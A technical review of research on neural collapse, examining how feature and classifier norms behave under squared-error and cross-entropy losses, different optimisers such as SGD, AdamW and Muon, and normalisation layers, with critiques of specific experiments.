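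Without any decay, squared error does not determine the scale of the features. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, point out that if the classifier is always the least-squares optimum, any invertible linear transformation of the features leaves its predictions unchanged. For example, if the features become ten times as long, the classifier's rows become a tenth as long.

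### Why is decay on the weights not a penalty on the features?

A penalty on features depends on the number of training images, but weight decay doesn't. If we duplicate every training image, the average loss and the penalty on the weights stay the same, so real training has the same optimum. But the unconstrained features model now has twice as many feature vectors to penalise. With λ_H unchanged, c rises by a factor of √2 and the margin at the optimum falls by about 0.35. To imitate weight decay, λ_H would have to shrink as the dataset grows.

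Depth also changes the length of the features relative to the classifier rows. In Garrod and Keating's model with several weight matrices, the features and all the matrices have the same nonzero singular values at any critical point. With one matrix, ten classes and the penalty from the λ = 0.001 row of the table, the classifier rows and class means both have length 2.9. With three matrices, the features that reach the last layer are a product of three factors, while the classifier is a single factor. The same penalty gives features of length 5.5 and rows of length 1.7.

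With two or more matrices, the all-zero solution is also a local minimum, however weak the decay. Near zero, the scores are a product of at least three small quantities, so a small increase in all of them adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss. This may be relevant to one of Rupa's runs, in which the features shrank to zero.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on a ResNet18. Ordinary weight decay gave test accuracies of 99.60% on MNIST and 78.42% on CIFAR-10, and penalising the last-layer features and classifier instead gave 99.57% and 77.92%. The networks collapsed to a similar degree under both penalties. This supports the simplified model's prediction about geometry but does not test its prediction about scale, because the measures of NC1 to NC3 in this experiment divide out the overall size.

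### Does collapse begin at a characteristic norm?

Rupa looked for a link between feature scale and when networks collapse. The main experiments trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers and a ResNet-20 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training switched from cross-entropy to squared error after 200 epochs. At every epoch, Rupa computed the average uncentred feature length and NC1, defined here as the total within-class variance divided by the total between-class variance.

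Collapse was defined as starting when NC1 first fell below a cut-off of 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the network. In a typical MNIST run of the fully connected network, the average norm fell from about 27 at epoch 10 to 1.06 when collapse began at epoch 310. The table gives the average norm at the start of collapse, with the variation between runs in brackets.

| Dataset | Fully connected network | ResNet-20 |
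|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.05 (6.2%) | 5.87 (0.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.37 (5.6%), NC1 below 0.05 | 1.68 (0.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 (7.3%), NC1 below 0.05 | 1.52 (0.5%) |

The average feature norm varies by less than 8% within each combination of network and dataset, but there is no simple rule for predicting it for a new combination. Switching from the fully connected network to the ResNet raises the norm by 458% on MNIST but only by 23% on Fashion-MNIST. The choice of optimiser doesn't explain this gap, since the norms on MNIST were 1.10 and 7.47 when both networks used Adam.

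Rupa also varied the fully connected network on MNIST. Widening its layers from 128 to 1,024 units moved the onset of collapse from epoch 383 to epoch 257, but lowered the feature norm at that point only from 1.24 to 1.08. Weight decay of 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave norms of 1.04, 0.98 and 1.08. The activation function mattered more: the norm was 1.03 with leaky ReLU, 2.12 with GELU and 3.26 with SiLU.

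Some of these differences come from the cut-off used to define when collapse begins. The norm is usually still falling when NC1 crosses 0.05, so a looser cut-off tends to give a larger norm. With ReLU, the norm is 1.08 at the strict cut-off and 1.81 at the loose one, which is close to the 2.12 for GELU at the same loose cut-off. On Fashion-MNIST, the fully connected network's norm fell from 1.37 to 1.17 after the recorded onset of collapse.

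### What happens when the features are rescaled?

Rupa tested whether the norm causes collapse by changing it at the switch to squared error, when the average norm was about 16. Multiplying the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 lowered the average to 4.9, and multiplying them by 3 raised it to 49. Training then continued from each version, with three runs per condition.

| Norm after rescaling | Epoch of collapse | Norm at collapse |
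|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 317 | 1.09 |
| 16 (unchanged) | 287 | 1.10 |
| 49 | 317 | 1.05 |

All nine runs settled at about the same norm, and the differences in when they collapsed were not statistically significant. If a low norm triggered collapse, the networks that started at 4.9 should have collapsed first. Rupa concludes that the norm is an attractor, a value to which training returns, and not a cause of collapse. All three starting values were above the final one, but the runs that started at 4.9 dipped to between 0.97 and 1.00 before rising again, which is some evidence that training also returns to this value from below.

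This is the most convincing experiment in the paper, and it fits the theory of squared error well, in which the targets fix the scores and weight decay gradually restores the balance between features and classifier after a rescaling. The norm crossed its characteristic value an average of 75 epochs before NC1 crossed 0.01, but it didn't predict collapse any earlier than the training loss or the gradient norm did.

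### Where did the pattern fail?

At a weight decay of 0.0005, none of the three runs of the fully connected network collapsed. NC1 stalled at about 0.03 and the feature norm stayed above its usual final value. This doesn't match the simplified model, in which stronger decay shortens the features until they reach zero.

ResNet-20 also failed to collapse on CIFAR-100 with any of three optimiser settings. Switching to squared error destabilised what the network had learned, which Rupa attributes to the targets, since each contains a single 1 and 99 zeros. Han and colleagues left CIFAR-100 and ImageNet out of their squared-error experiments because earlier work found that datasets with more than ten classes need a rescaled version of the loss. The failure may therefore have more to do with squared error than with whether networks can collapse when there are many classes.

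The vision transformer provides little independent support, because its stable norm comes largely from the normalisation layer. Before this layer, the average norm was 907 and varied by 15.5% across three runs. NC1 levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021.

### Does the characteristic norm apply to cross-entropy?

Rupa trained one network on MNIST with cross-entropy alone for 600 epochs. It reached 99% training accuracy by epoch 20, but its feature norm stayed between 11 and 25, and NC1 never fell below 0.076. Rupa treats this as consistent with the paper's rule, since the norm stayed high and the network didn't collapse. But a single run with neither a low norm nor collapse can't show that the two are linked. Cross-entropy also has a different equilibrium, so there is no reason to expect collapse at a norm near 1.

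Other networks have collapsed under cross-entropy in less time. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, and all their measures of collapse fell towards zero with each of three optimisers, including Adam at Rupa's initial learning rate. Their network and learning-rate schedule differed from Rupa's, so Rupa's result may not hold for other set-ups.

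One of Rupa's results may be a case of collapse under cross-entropy. The paper counts epochs from the start of training and describes a cross-entropy phase of 200 epochs, yet it reports that ResNet-20 collapsed on MNIST at epoch 110. Either the cross-entropy phase was shorter for this network, or the network collapsed before that phase ended. Collapse under cross-entropy would help explain why its norm of 5.87 is so much larger than the others.

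In theory, long features might make collapse harder to reach. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (2023) gives a lower bound on how closely the features of a class align when the loss is within ε of the minimum for the given norms. The possible misalignment grows with √ε and exponentially with the product of the feature and classifier norms, so a network with long vectors can be very close to the lowest possible loss while its features are still spread out. The bound only limits how large the spread can be, so it doesn't prove that the norm caused the stall in Rupa's run.

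Rupa instead explains the stall by saying that Han and colleagues established collapse under cross-entropy only asymptotically, but Han and colleagues prove collapse for squared error, in a model that continually rescales the features to keep their within-class covariance fixed. They use cross-entropy only for comparison, with measurements from the 2020 networks, and find that features usually gather at their class means faster under squared error. Rupa also credits the two-phase protocol to Han and colleagues and to Papyan and colleagues, but neither study switched losses during training. Ji and colleagues' theorem on gradient flow is closer to the asymptotic result that Rupa describes.

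A direct test would repeat the weight-decay experiment under cross-entropy, over a much wider range of λ. In the simplified model, lowering λ from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lengthens the features by only about 10%. Rupa's range is too narrow to detect such a slow change, given three runs per setting and differences of several per cent between runs.

### Can the average be stable while the classes differ?

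Rupa's stable average is compatible with unequal class norms. An example is the squared-error model without biases, with ten classes and weak penalties that would normally give rows and features length 1. If the penalty on features is twice as strong for five of the classes, the product of row length and feature length still stays close to 1 for every class, so the network fits its targets as well as before. But in those five classes, the features are 0.84 times as long as in the others, and the rows are 1.19 times as long. After centring, the norm variation is about 0.08.

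If training rescaled all these features by the same factor, they could return to exactly the same average, as in Rupa's intervention, and still have unequal norms. Conversely, in the balanced cross-entropy model, the class norms are exactly equal at every penalty below the point where the vectors vanish, but their common length can be anything from almost zero upwards.

Theories of squared error also treat the two questions separately. *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers* (2021) predicts collapse for networks with batch normalisation and weight decay, whatever norm they settle at. Han and colleagues did compare norms between classes in their squared-error networks, and report that the norms of both class means and classifier rows approach equality. Rupa's code already computes the centred class means to measure their angles, so it could also report how much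 their norms vary.

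## Does the choice of optimiser decide whether norms equalise?

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, strongly affects how far a network collapses in a given number of epochs, but there is much less evidence that it decides whether class norms become equal. In the main study, Zhao and colleagues planned almost 3,900 training runs and found that AdamW, a widely used optimiser, doesn't produce full collapse. The clearest failures under AdamW, however, are in the classifier rows. In AdamW's best run, the class means must have had nearly equal norms.

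### Two ways to apply weight decay

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight w, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Coupled decay adds λw to the gradient before the optimiser processes it, just as if the loss contained the penalty (λ/2)w². Decoupled decay leaves the gradient alone and shrinks the weight directly. For plain SGD the two are identical:

w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

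Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and divides m by √v, so that all weights move at similar speeds. Apart from small technical corrections, the two versions are:

- Adam with coupled decay: w ← w − η m/√v, where m and v are averages of g + λw and its square
- AdamW: w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m/√v, where m and v are averages of g and its square

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW and proved that, for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, no choice of λ makes an L2 penalty equivalent to decoupled weight decay. With an L2 penalty, Adam divides the decay term by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. A weight whose gradients are typically ten times larger therefore decays about a tenth as fast, whereas AdamW's decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

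*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that coupled and decoupled decay also differ for SGD with momentum. Momentum carries a fraction β of each step over to the next. Coupled decay accumulates through momentum, which multiplies its effect by 1/(1 − β). Decoupled decay doesn't accumulate, so at the same λ it is ten times weaker when β = 0.9.

### How far did each optimiser collapse?

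Zhao and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared SGD, Adam and Signum, each with coupled and decoupled weight decay. Signum uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. Combining these setups with three learning rates, six momentum values and six decay strengths gave 3,888 runs of 200 epochs. About 2,500 of them reached 99% training accuracy.

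The first table gives the final values for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with a recipe modelled on the 2020 experiments. A "W" marks decoupled decay.

| Optimiser | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

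Coupled decay did better on every measure. But one recipe can't suit six optimisers equally well, so the researchers also selected the run with the lowest NC3 for each optimiser.

| Optimiser | Decay strength | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 5 | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

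SGDW now does as well as SGD. AdamW has the lowest NC2 of the four optimisers, but its NC0 and NC3 remain high, a combination that Zhao and colleagues call partial neural collapse.

Ten times more training improved NC1 and NC2 for AdamW at some weight decay strengths but barely changed NC0 or NC3. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs with AdamW also failed to reach full collapse, although the strongest decay tested was only 0.001. The results for small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 are less clear. With both Adam and AdamW, NC3 first fell and then rose as decay increased, and the results include runs with training accuracies as low as 50%.

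### Why do the rows sum to zero under SGD?

NC0 measures the length of the sum of the classifier rows. Zhao and colleagues can predict it exactly for SGD because of a simple property of cross-entropy. For one example with feature h, the gradient for the row of class c is

(p_c − y_c) h

where p_c is the predicted probability, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the labels sum to 1, so the gradients of all the rows sum to zero. The loss therefore never changes the sum of the rows, s, and only decay can. Under SGDW, after t steps,

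s_t = (1 − ηλ)^t s_0

The proof holds for any network with a linear last layer. With the learning rate (0.0679) and decay (0.0005) of the 2020 recipe, the formula predicts a fall of about 69% over 200 epochs, close to the 68.9% measured for SGDW.

Under SGD with coupled decay, s also shrinks exponentially, but momentum makes it shrink faster. For small steps, s loses a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step. Without decay, s keeps its initial value. Collapse can still occur, because the rows can grow until s is negligible by comparison.

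### Why does AdamW leave a common vector in the rows?

Suppose there are ten classes and the features already form a simplex, with one coordinate per class. For each coordinate, the gradients of the ten classifier weights are then proportional to −9 for the matching class and +1 for each of the other nine, so they sum to zero. An optimiser that keeps only the signs of the gradients replaces −9 with −1, so the sum becomes 8.

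This is the core of the theorem on sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages. The features stay fixed at the simplex and the classifier starts at zero. With decoupled decay, each row ends up with one entry of 1/λ and nine of −1/λ, and for C classes

‖s‖²/C → (C − 2)²/λ²

With coupled decay, a suitably decreasing learning rate brings s to zero. At first all the weights grow at the same speed. The nine smaller gradients are the first to come into balance with the decay, while the tenth weight keeps growing until it is nine times as large as each of the others. (The paper's summary table lists these two results the wrong way round.)

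The difference also has a more general cause. If training with coupled decay converges, then g + λw = 0 for every weight, so each row equals its gradient times −1/λ. Since the gradients sum to zero, the rows do too. AdamW converges to a different point, so the proof that equal norms minimise the penalised loss doesn't directly apply to it.

The same imbalance arises in language models, whose classifier has one row per word or word fragment. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the imbalance to differences in v between rows and restores the zero sum by averaging v over all rows. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) keeps the average row near zero, because a large average row can make the scores diverge.

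### Does a failure of NC0 mean unequal norms?

In the sign-descent theorem, NC0 fails but the row norms are exactly equal. With ten classes, each row has one entry of 1/λ and nine of −1/λ, so its length is √10/λ. The average row is −0.8/λ in every coordinate. Subtracting it leaves one entry of 1.8/λ and nine of −0.2/λ in each row, and these centred rows form a perfect simplex ETF.

The subtraction doesn't affect the classifier's predictions. Adding the same vector v to every row changes every score by v · h, so the margins stay the same. NC0 can therefore be arbitrarily large in a network that makes the same predictions as a fully collapsed one.

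A vector shared by all rows can also make their norms unequal even when the centred rows have equal norms, just as the global mean can for class means. Anyone measuring row norms under AdamW should therefore subtract the average row first.

The common vector may also explain AdamW's high NC3. The centred class means sum to zero, so any common vector in the rows counts as misalignment. If the rows were otherwise perfectly aligned, a common vector with 23% of their total squared length would produce AdamW's best value of 0.49. Across 399 runs of ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, NC0 accounted for 73% of the variation in NC3. Computing NC3 with the average row removed would test this explanation directly, but Zhao and colleagues don't report it.

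The paper defines separate norm measures for class means and rows but gives no values for them. Its NC2 still limits how much the class-mean norms can vary, because it is computed from the Gram matrix, which includes the squared norms. AdamW's best run has an NC2 of 0.14, which for ten balanced classes allows a norm variation of at most about 0.07. That maximum would occur if one class mean were 24% shorter than the other nine, so the class-mean norms in this run were close to equal. The best SGD run has an NC2 of 0.19, which gives a slightly looser limit of 0.11.

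At the other extreme, SignumW with the common recipe has an NC2 of 1.15. This is close to the maximum for ten classes, which occurs when all centred class means lie on one line. The norms could then be equal only if five classes sat at one point and five at the opposite point. The norms in this run are therefore probably unequal, though the combined measure doesn't prove it. AdamW's NC2 of 0.54 with the same recipe is too high to put a useful limit on how unequal its norms are.

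### Does the form of decay matter, or its strength?

Zhao and colleagues also moved gradually from AdamW to Adam by splitting a total weight decay of 0.0005 between AdamW's decoupled form and Adam's coupled form. For ResNet9 on MNIST, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly as the coupled share increased, while validation accuracy hardly changed.

This experiment varies the strength of the decay as well as its form. At the learning rates used in the main experiments with AdamW, a decoupled decay of 0.0005 shrinks a weight by only 2% to 16% over all 200 epochs, so the AdamW end is close to training without decay. Coupled decay gets stronger late in training, because the gradients shrink and Adam divides by a smaller √v. The AdamW run with a decay of 5 separates the two effects better. In that run, strong decay was enough to lower NC1 and NC2, but not NC0 or NC3. Strength therefore seems to matter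 more than coupling for the class means.

The momentum results have a similar problem. With SGD and a weight decay of 0.005, runs with momentum 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost the same training loss but clearly different measures of collapse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that momentum does more than speed up the fall in the loss. But the higher momentum also triples the effective learning rate, and with it the amount of decay per step. In the time the 0.7 run takes to halve the sum of its rows, the 0.9 run reduces it to an eighth. Lowering the learning rate to compensate would show whether momentum has any further effect.

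Removing decay altogether gave much weaker collapse. The table shows the lowest values for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with SGD.

| Training | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay, 2,000 epochs | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| With decay, 200 epochs | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

The runs without decay fitted the training set perfectly after 40 epochs, and training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 improved the measures only slightly. The researchers conclude that decay is essential in runs of practical length but don't rule out eventual collapse without it. Theory predicts such slow progress. If the distance from collapse falls like 1/log t, ten times as many steps reduce it by only about 17% here. The learning rate also dropped to a hundredth of its initial value, which slowed late progress further. These results show that decay speeds up collapse, but they don't show that norms stay unequal without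 it.

### Would Muon equalise the norms?

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. If the averaged gradient has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon takes the step UVᵀ, which sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of such optimisers on neural collapse as largely unexplored, and the studies of Muon below don't report class norms.

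Applied to the classifier, exact Muon would favour equal row norms very directly. The gradient rows sum to zero, and averaging over steps preserves this. If the averaged gradient otherwise has full rank, then

(UVᵀ)(UVᵀ)ᵀ = UUᵀ = I − (1/C) 1 1ᵀ

This is the Gram matrix of a simplex ETF, so the rows of every update have equal length and simplex angles, even when the classes have different sizes. A classifier that starts at zero would have equal row norms after one step, but later updates can point in other directions, and the sum of the updates need not be a simplex. The rows of each update also sum to zero, so even decoupled decay would remove any vector common to all rows of the classifier. AdamW's problem therefore comes from combining decoupled decay with rescaling of individual weights, not from decoupling alone.

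This argument rarely applies to language models. ASAP Seminar's *Muon knowledge Slides* describe the usual setup for transformers, in which Adam trains the output layer and Muon trains the weight matrices inside the network. Muon can then affect the class means only through the features.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, used effective rank to measure how many directions the features use. In a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the average over layers was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. A simplex needs many equally used directions, so Muon's higher effective rank is a step towards one. But a perfect simplex for 1,000 classes has an effective rank of 999, and features can spread over many directions while their class norms differ.

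The optimiser may also change the norms during training without changing where they end up. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, solved a linear model with squared error and classes of unequal size. In one example, the classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. Early in gradient descent, the row lengths are proportional to these shares, which gives a norm variation of 0.37. Under an idealised Muon without momentum, all the rows grow at the same speed, so the norm variation is zero until the model fits the rarest class. Both methods end with row lengths of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62, a norm variation of 0.11.

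Cross-entropy without weight decay has no finite endpoint, so the optimiser can also affect the final direction. For a linear classifier on fixed, separable features, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* analyses the exact version of Muon, which maximises the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weights. Practical versions only approximate UVᵀ, using a few steps of an iterative method and a small stabilising constant. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) proves that Muon with this approximation instead maximises the margin relative to the total squared length of the rows, as gradient descent does. In that setting, Muon's tendency towards equal singular values doesn't determine the final direction.

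## What happens when the network or the loss fixes the norms?

A normalisation layer before the classifier can set the feature norms, or the loss can divide every feature vector by its length. Nearly equal norms may then come from the design rather than from training, which makes them weaker evidence that cross-entropy favours equal norms. How much weaker depends on what the layer or the loss fixes.

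### Batch normalisation fixes only an average

Batch normalisation treats each feature coordinate separately. It subtracts the coordinate's mean over a batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a trainable gain γ_k and adds a trainable shift. If the shifts are zero, then

average of ‖h‖² over the batch = γ_1² + … + γ_p²

The layer does not fix the length of any single feature. Suppose two coordinates have gains of 1, and the examples of four classes sit at (1.26, 1.26), (−1.26, −1.26), (0.63, −0.63) and (−0.63, 0.63). Both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, as the layer requires, but two of the class means are twice as long as the others, which gives a norm variation of 0.33. So if the norms after such a layer are equal, the equality comes from training.

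The layer also helps justify the unconstrained features model, because weight decay on the gains is exactly a penalty on the average squared feature length. This penalty applies equally to all classes and doesn't grow with the number of training images.

In *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, Pan and Cao use this fact to derive a version of their bound on misaligned features that depends on weight decay. They assume balanced classes, no biases, and weight decay of strength λ on the gains and classifier rows. If the regularised loss is within a small ε of its minimum, then

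- average cosine between features of one class ≥ 1 − A√ε
- average cosine between features of two different classes ≤ −1/(C−1) + A ε^(1/6)

The factor A can be exponentially large in C/λ. The theorem doesn't treat the features as free variables, but it also doesn't show that training gets close to the minimum.

Pan and Cao point out that cosines don't measure whether norms are equal. Equal norms do follow in the limit if the layer normalises over the whole training set, because the class means then sum to zero and must have equal lengths if their angles are exactly those of a simplex. The bound is too loose to give a useful number. With ten classes and a weight decay of 0.0005, C/λ is 20,000. In their experiments, collapse was strongest with both batch normalisation and strong weight decay, but they measured only cosines. Practical networks rarely have batch normalisation directly before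 the classifier.

### Layer normalisation fixes features, not class means

Layer normalisation instead sets each example's feature vector to length √p. A trainable gain and shift usually follow, so the final lengths are only nearly fixed. With gains between 0.9 and 1.1 and no shift, every length lies between 0.9√p and 1.1√p. This is why the average norm in Rupa's vision transformer was so stable. Súkeník and colleagues' collapse theorem for deep transformers and residual networks also relies on layer normalisation.

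Even exactly equal feature lengths don't make the class means equally long. If every feature has length ℓ, and v_c is the average squared distance of class c's features from their mean, then

‖μ_c‖² = ℓ² − v_c

With ℓ = 1, a class with v_c = 0.1 has a mean of length 0.95, while a class with v_c = 0.4 has a mean of length 0.77. Before full collapse, the uncentred class means therefore differ in length only because the classes differ in spread. Once collapse is complete, the equal-norm condition holds for any loss if the global mean is zero.

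### Putting features and rows on a sphere

Normalised softmax goes further and divides both the features and the classifier rows by their lengths. It usually leaves out the biases, so the score of class c is

z_c = s · cos(angle between w_c and h)

The researcher chooses the scale factor s, though many papers instead set a temperature, 1/s. Lengthening a raw feature no longer changes any score, so the feature can lower the loss only by changing direction.

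Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, studied this problem with one free feature vector per class. They proved that if the feature dimension is at least C − 1, the loss is lowest exactly when the features form a simplex ETF and each row equals its feature. Their proof uses the convexity of the exponential and of the loss, much like the proof for penalised features. Because the theorem assumes equal norms, it explains the angles but not why norms become equal in an ordinary network.

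Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features*, asked whether training can reach this optimum. They assumed classes of equal size and more feature coordinates than classes. They proved that every local minimum on the sphere is global and that at every other critical point the loss curves downwards in some direction. The proof requires an upper limit on s, which is 1,020 for ten classes and 512 coordinates, far above any practical setting.

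They also compared normalisation with penalties on the features and classifier rows. On CIFAR-100, after 100 epochs without augmentation, normalisation raised test accuracy from 55.3% to 58.6% for a ResNet18 and from 48.9% to 56.4% for a ResNet50. It also reduced within-class variation on test images. Their NC2 measure uses the classifier rows, which all have length 1 in the normalised networks, so it measures only angles in those networks.

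One of their simulations shows how unequal norms can hurt accuracy. With 100 classes in two dimensions, free features and classifier rows gave an average accuracy of 49.9%, while normalised ones gave 100% despite a higher loss (3.84 compared with 1.63). This is probably because, without biases, a row that lies inside the polygon formed by the other rows never gives the highest score for any feature. When all rows have the same length and different directions, none lies inside the polygon formed by the others, so every class can get the highest score.

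### The scale factor brings back the slow convergence

Fixing the norms doesn't remove the trade-off between wide margins and fast convergence. At full collapse, the lowest possible loss is

log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−sC/(C − 1)))

With ten classes and s = 1, this is 1.38, so the network gives the correct class a probability of only 25% even when the geometry is perfect. A large s allows much higher confidence, but it makes the errors that drive training disappear early. If an example's cosine with its own row exceeds its cosine with each of the other nine rows by 0.3, the wrong classes have a total probability of 0.45 at s = 8, but only about 0.00000004 at s = 64.

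*Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* shows that once every example is correctly classified, the speed at which the scores approach their collapsed values falls exponentially as s grows. In an experiment with ResNet18 on MNIST at a fixed learning rate, every score came close to its collapsed value after 31 epochs at s = 5, 435 at s = 8 and 2,083 at s = 9.5. At s = 10 and above, this took more than 4,000 epochs. Face-recognition systems often use s = 64.

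The paper also reports that classes on CIFAR-10 are less compact and less separated at large scales, even with 100% training accuracy. The epoch counts are better evidence, because the cross-entropy values for s = 64 need checking. Compactness is 0.766 and separability is 0.221, which add up to 0.987, but under the paper's definitions the sum must be at least 1.

In ordinary cross-entropy training, growing norms similarly shrink the errors and slow the approach to collapse. In a normalised network, the researcher can keep s moderate. Yaras and colleagues found the strongest collapse near s = 5 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

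### Do free norms stop cross-entropy from collapsing?

In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas and colleagues argue that the freedom to trade the length of the classifier's rows against the length of the features keeps the network from settling into one geometry. They therefore normalise both. They tested NormFace, which is plain normalised softmax, and two new losses that also change which vectors the loss compares. NTCE compares each class's row with all the features in the batch, and NONL does the same but leaves features of the row's own class out of the comparison set.

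They measured the geometry by effective rank, which reflects how many directions the class means spread across. They divided the eigenvalues of the covariance of the class means by their sum, took the entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiated it. A simplex ETF reaches the maximum of C − 1. The table also gives test accuracies in per cent. "Transfer" is the average score on eight other datasets after training a new classifier on the frozen features. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest.

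| Loss | Rank, CIFAR-10 (max. 9) | Rank, CIFAR-100 (max. 99) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Transfer | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8.6 | 57.1 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 37.4 |
| Classifier fixed as a simplex | 8.9 | 94.8 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| NormFace | 9.0 | 96.2 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 35.9 |
| NTCE | 9.0 | 99.0 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 68.3 | 39.0 |
| NONL | 9.0 | 99.0 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 70.7 | 40.0 |

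The large gap on CIFAR-100 is good evidence that the class means under cross-entropy were far from a simplex in this experiment. But it doesn't show that their norms were unequal, because effective rank depends on both norms and angles. Fifty pairs of opposite class means, all equally long, could have an effective rank of 50. Unequal norms alone could also lower the rank this far, but only if they were extremely unequal. If 100 class means were perpendicular before centring, and half were twice as long as the rest, the rank would still be about 82. To bring it down to 57, the long ones would have to be more than five times as long as the short ones. So the angles probably account for much of the shortfall.

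The CIFAR-10 rank of 8.6, though close to the maximum, is possible even if one class mean is half as long as the other nine. A rank of 99.0 out of 99 limits the variation in norms much more, to about 0.02. But those networks normalise their features, so nearly equal norms are unsurprising.

The theoretical argument also needs a correction, because halving all the rows and doubling all the features changes only the common scale and leaves the norm variation the same. Stretching all features along one direction while shrinking all rows along it also preserves every score, but it can make the norms unequal because it lengthens some class means more than others. The proof for penalised features excludes this at the optimum, and without penalties the mismatch becomes relatively smaller as the norms grow. In theory, therefore, free norms can make equalisation very slow, but they don't rule it out.

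The experiment can't show whether the networks were approaching collapse slowly or would never reach it. Koromilas and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks for 1,000 epochs, but their weight decay was 0.0001, a fifth of the value that Papyan and colleagues used on the same datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker decay slows collapse. The learning rate also fell to a thousandth of its initial value, which would have slowed late progress further. A cross-entropy run with stronger weight decay and a separate measurement of norm variation would be a fairer test.

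Supervised contrastive learning also gives every feature a length of one, but it trains the features by comparing them with one another, without classifier rows. Its class means reached an effective rank of only 66.7 on CIFAR-100. Fixed feature norms are therefore not enough to produce a simplex in practice, and some of the success of the other losses must come from something other than fixed norms.

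The evidence for faster convergence is stronger. On CIFAR-100, NormFace needed 7.4% of the iterations that cross-entropy took to reach the same effective rank for the class means, and 66.3% for the classifier rows.

### Where do the accuracy gains come from?

NormFace is the cleanest test of fixed norms, because NTCE and NONL also change the comparisons. It raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on ImageNet and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, and made no difference on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Small differences on CIFAR are hard to interpret, because Koromilas and colleagues tried 11 temperatures and reported the best one for each method. This favours the normalised losses, since plain cross-entropy has no temperature to tune.

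The long-tailed results suggest that norms are not the main cause. NormFace did worse than cross-entropy on long-tailed CIFAR-100 at all three levels of imbalance, while NTCE and NONL did better. But on long-tailed CIFAR-10, normalisation helped at the highest imbalance, where accuracy was 70.2% with cross-entropy, 74.3% with NormFace and 77.3% with NTCE.

Transfer performance doesn't simply follow the geometry either. NONL improved the average transfer score by 3.7 points, and about two-fifths of the total gain came from one dataset of car models. Fixing the classifier as a perfect simplex produced a far higher effective rank than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, but a transfer score 12.4 points lower. A more regular arrangement of class means may help transfer, but these results don't show that it is sufficient.

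### What does a network lose without feature norms?

A feature's length can carry information that its direction doesn't. Hard examples tend to have shorter features, and so do inputs from outside the training classes. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) attribute the second pattern to training, which pushes features from the training classes outwards as they form a simplex but doesn't push other features in the same way. Their detector scores how well the centred feature aligns with the classifier's row for the predicted class, adds a multiple of the feature's length, and treats inputs with a low total as coming from outside the training classes.

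*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) measured the difference in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. After the global mean was subtracted, features of images that resembled the training classes but belonged to none of them were 0.84 times as long as those of training images. For very different images, the ratio was 0.76. Part of this gap may arise just because the images were not in the training set, since features of new images from familiar classes can also be shorter. Centring matters too. In a separate comparison of uncentred features from the same kind of network, the average length was 6.25 for familiar inputs and 5.93 for unfamiliar ones, a difference of only 5%.

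Abrahao's method trains the network to widen this gap in length. The method didn't improve a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which Abrahao attributes partly to the layer normalisation before the classifier, because it erases the differences in length. The transformer also didn't reach collapse on such a small dataset, which may have contributed.

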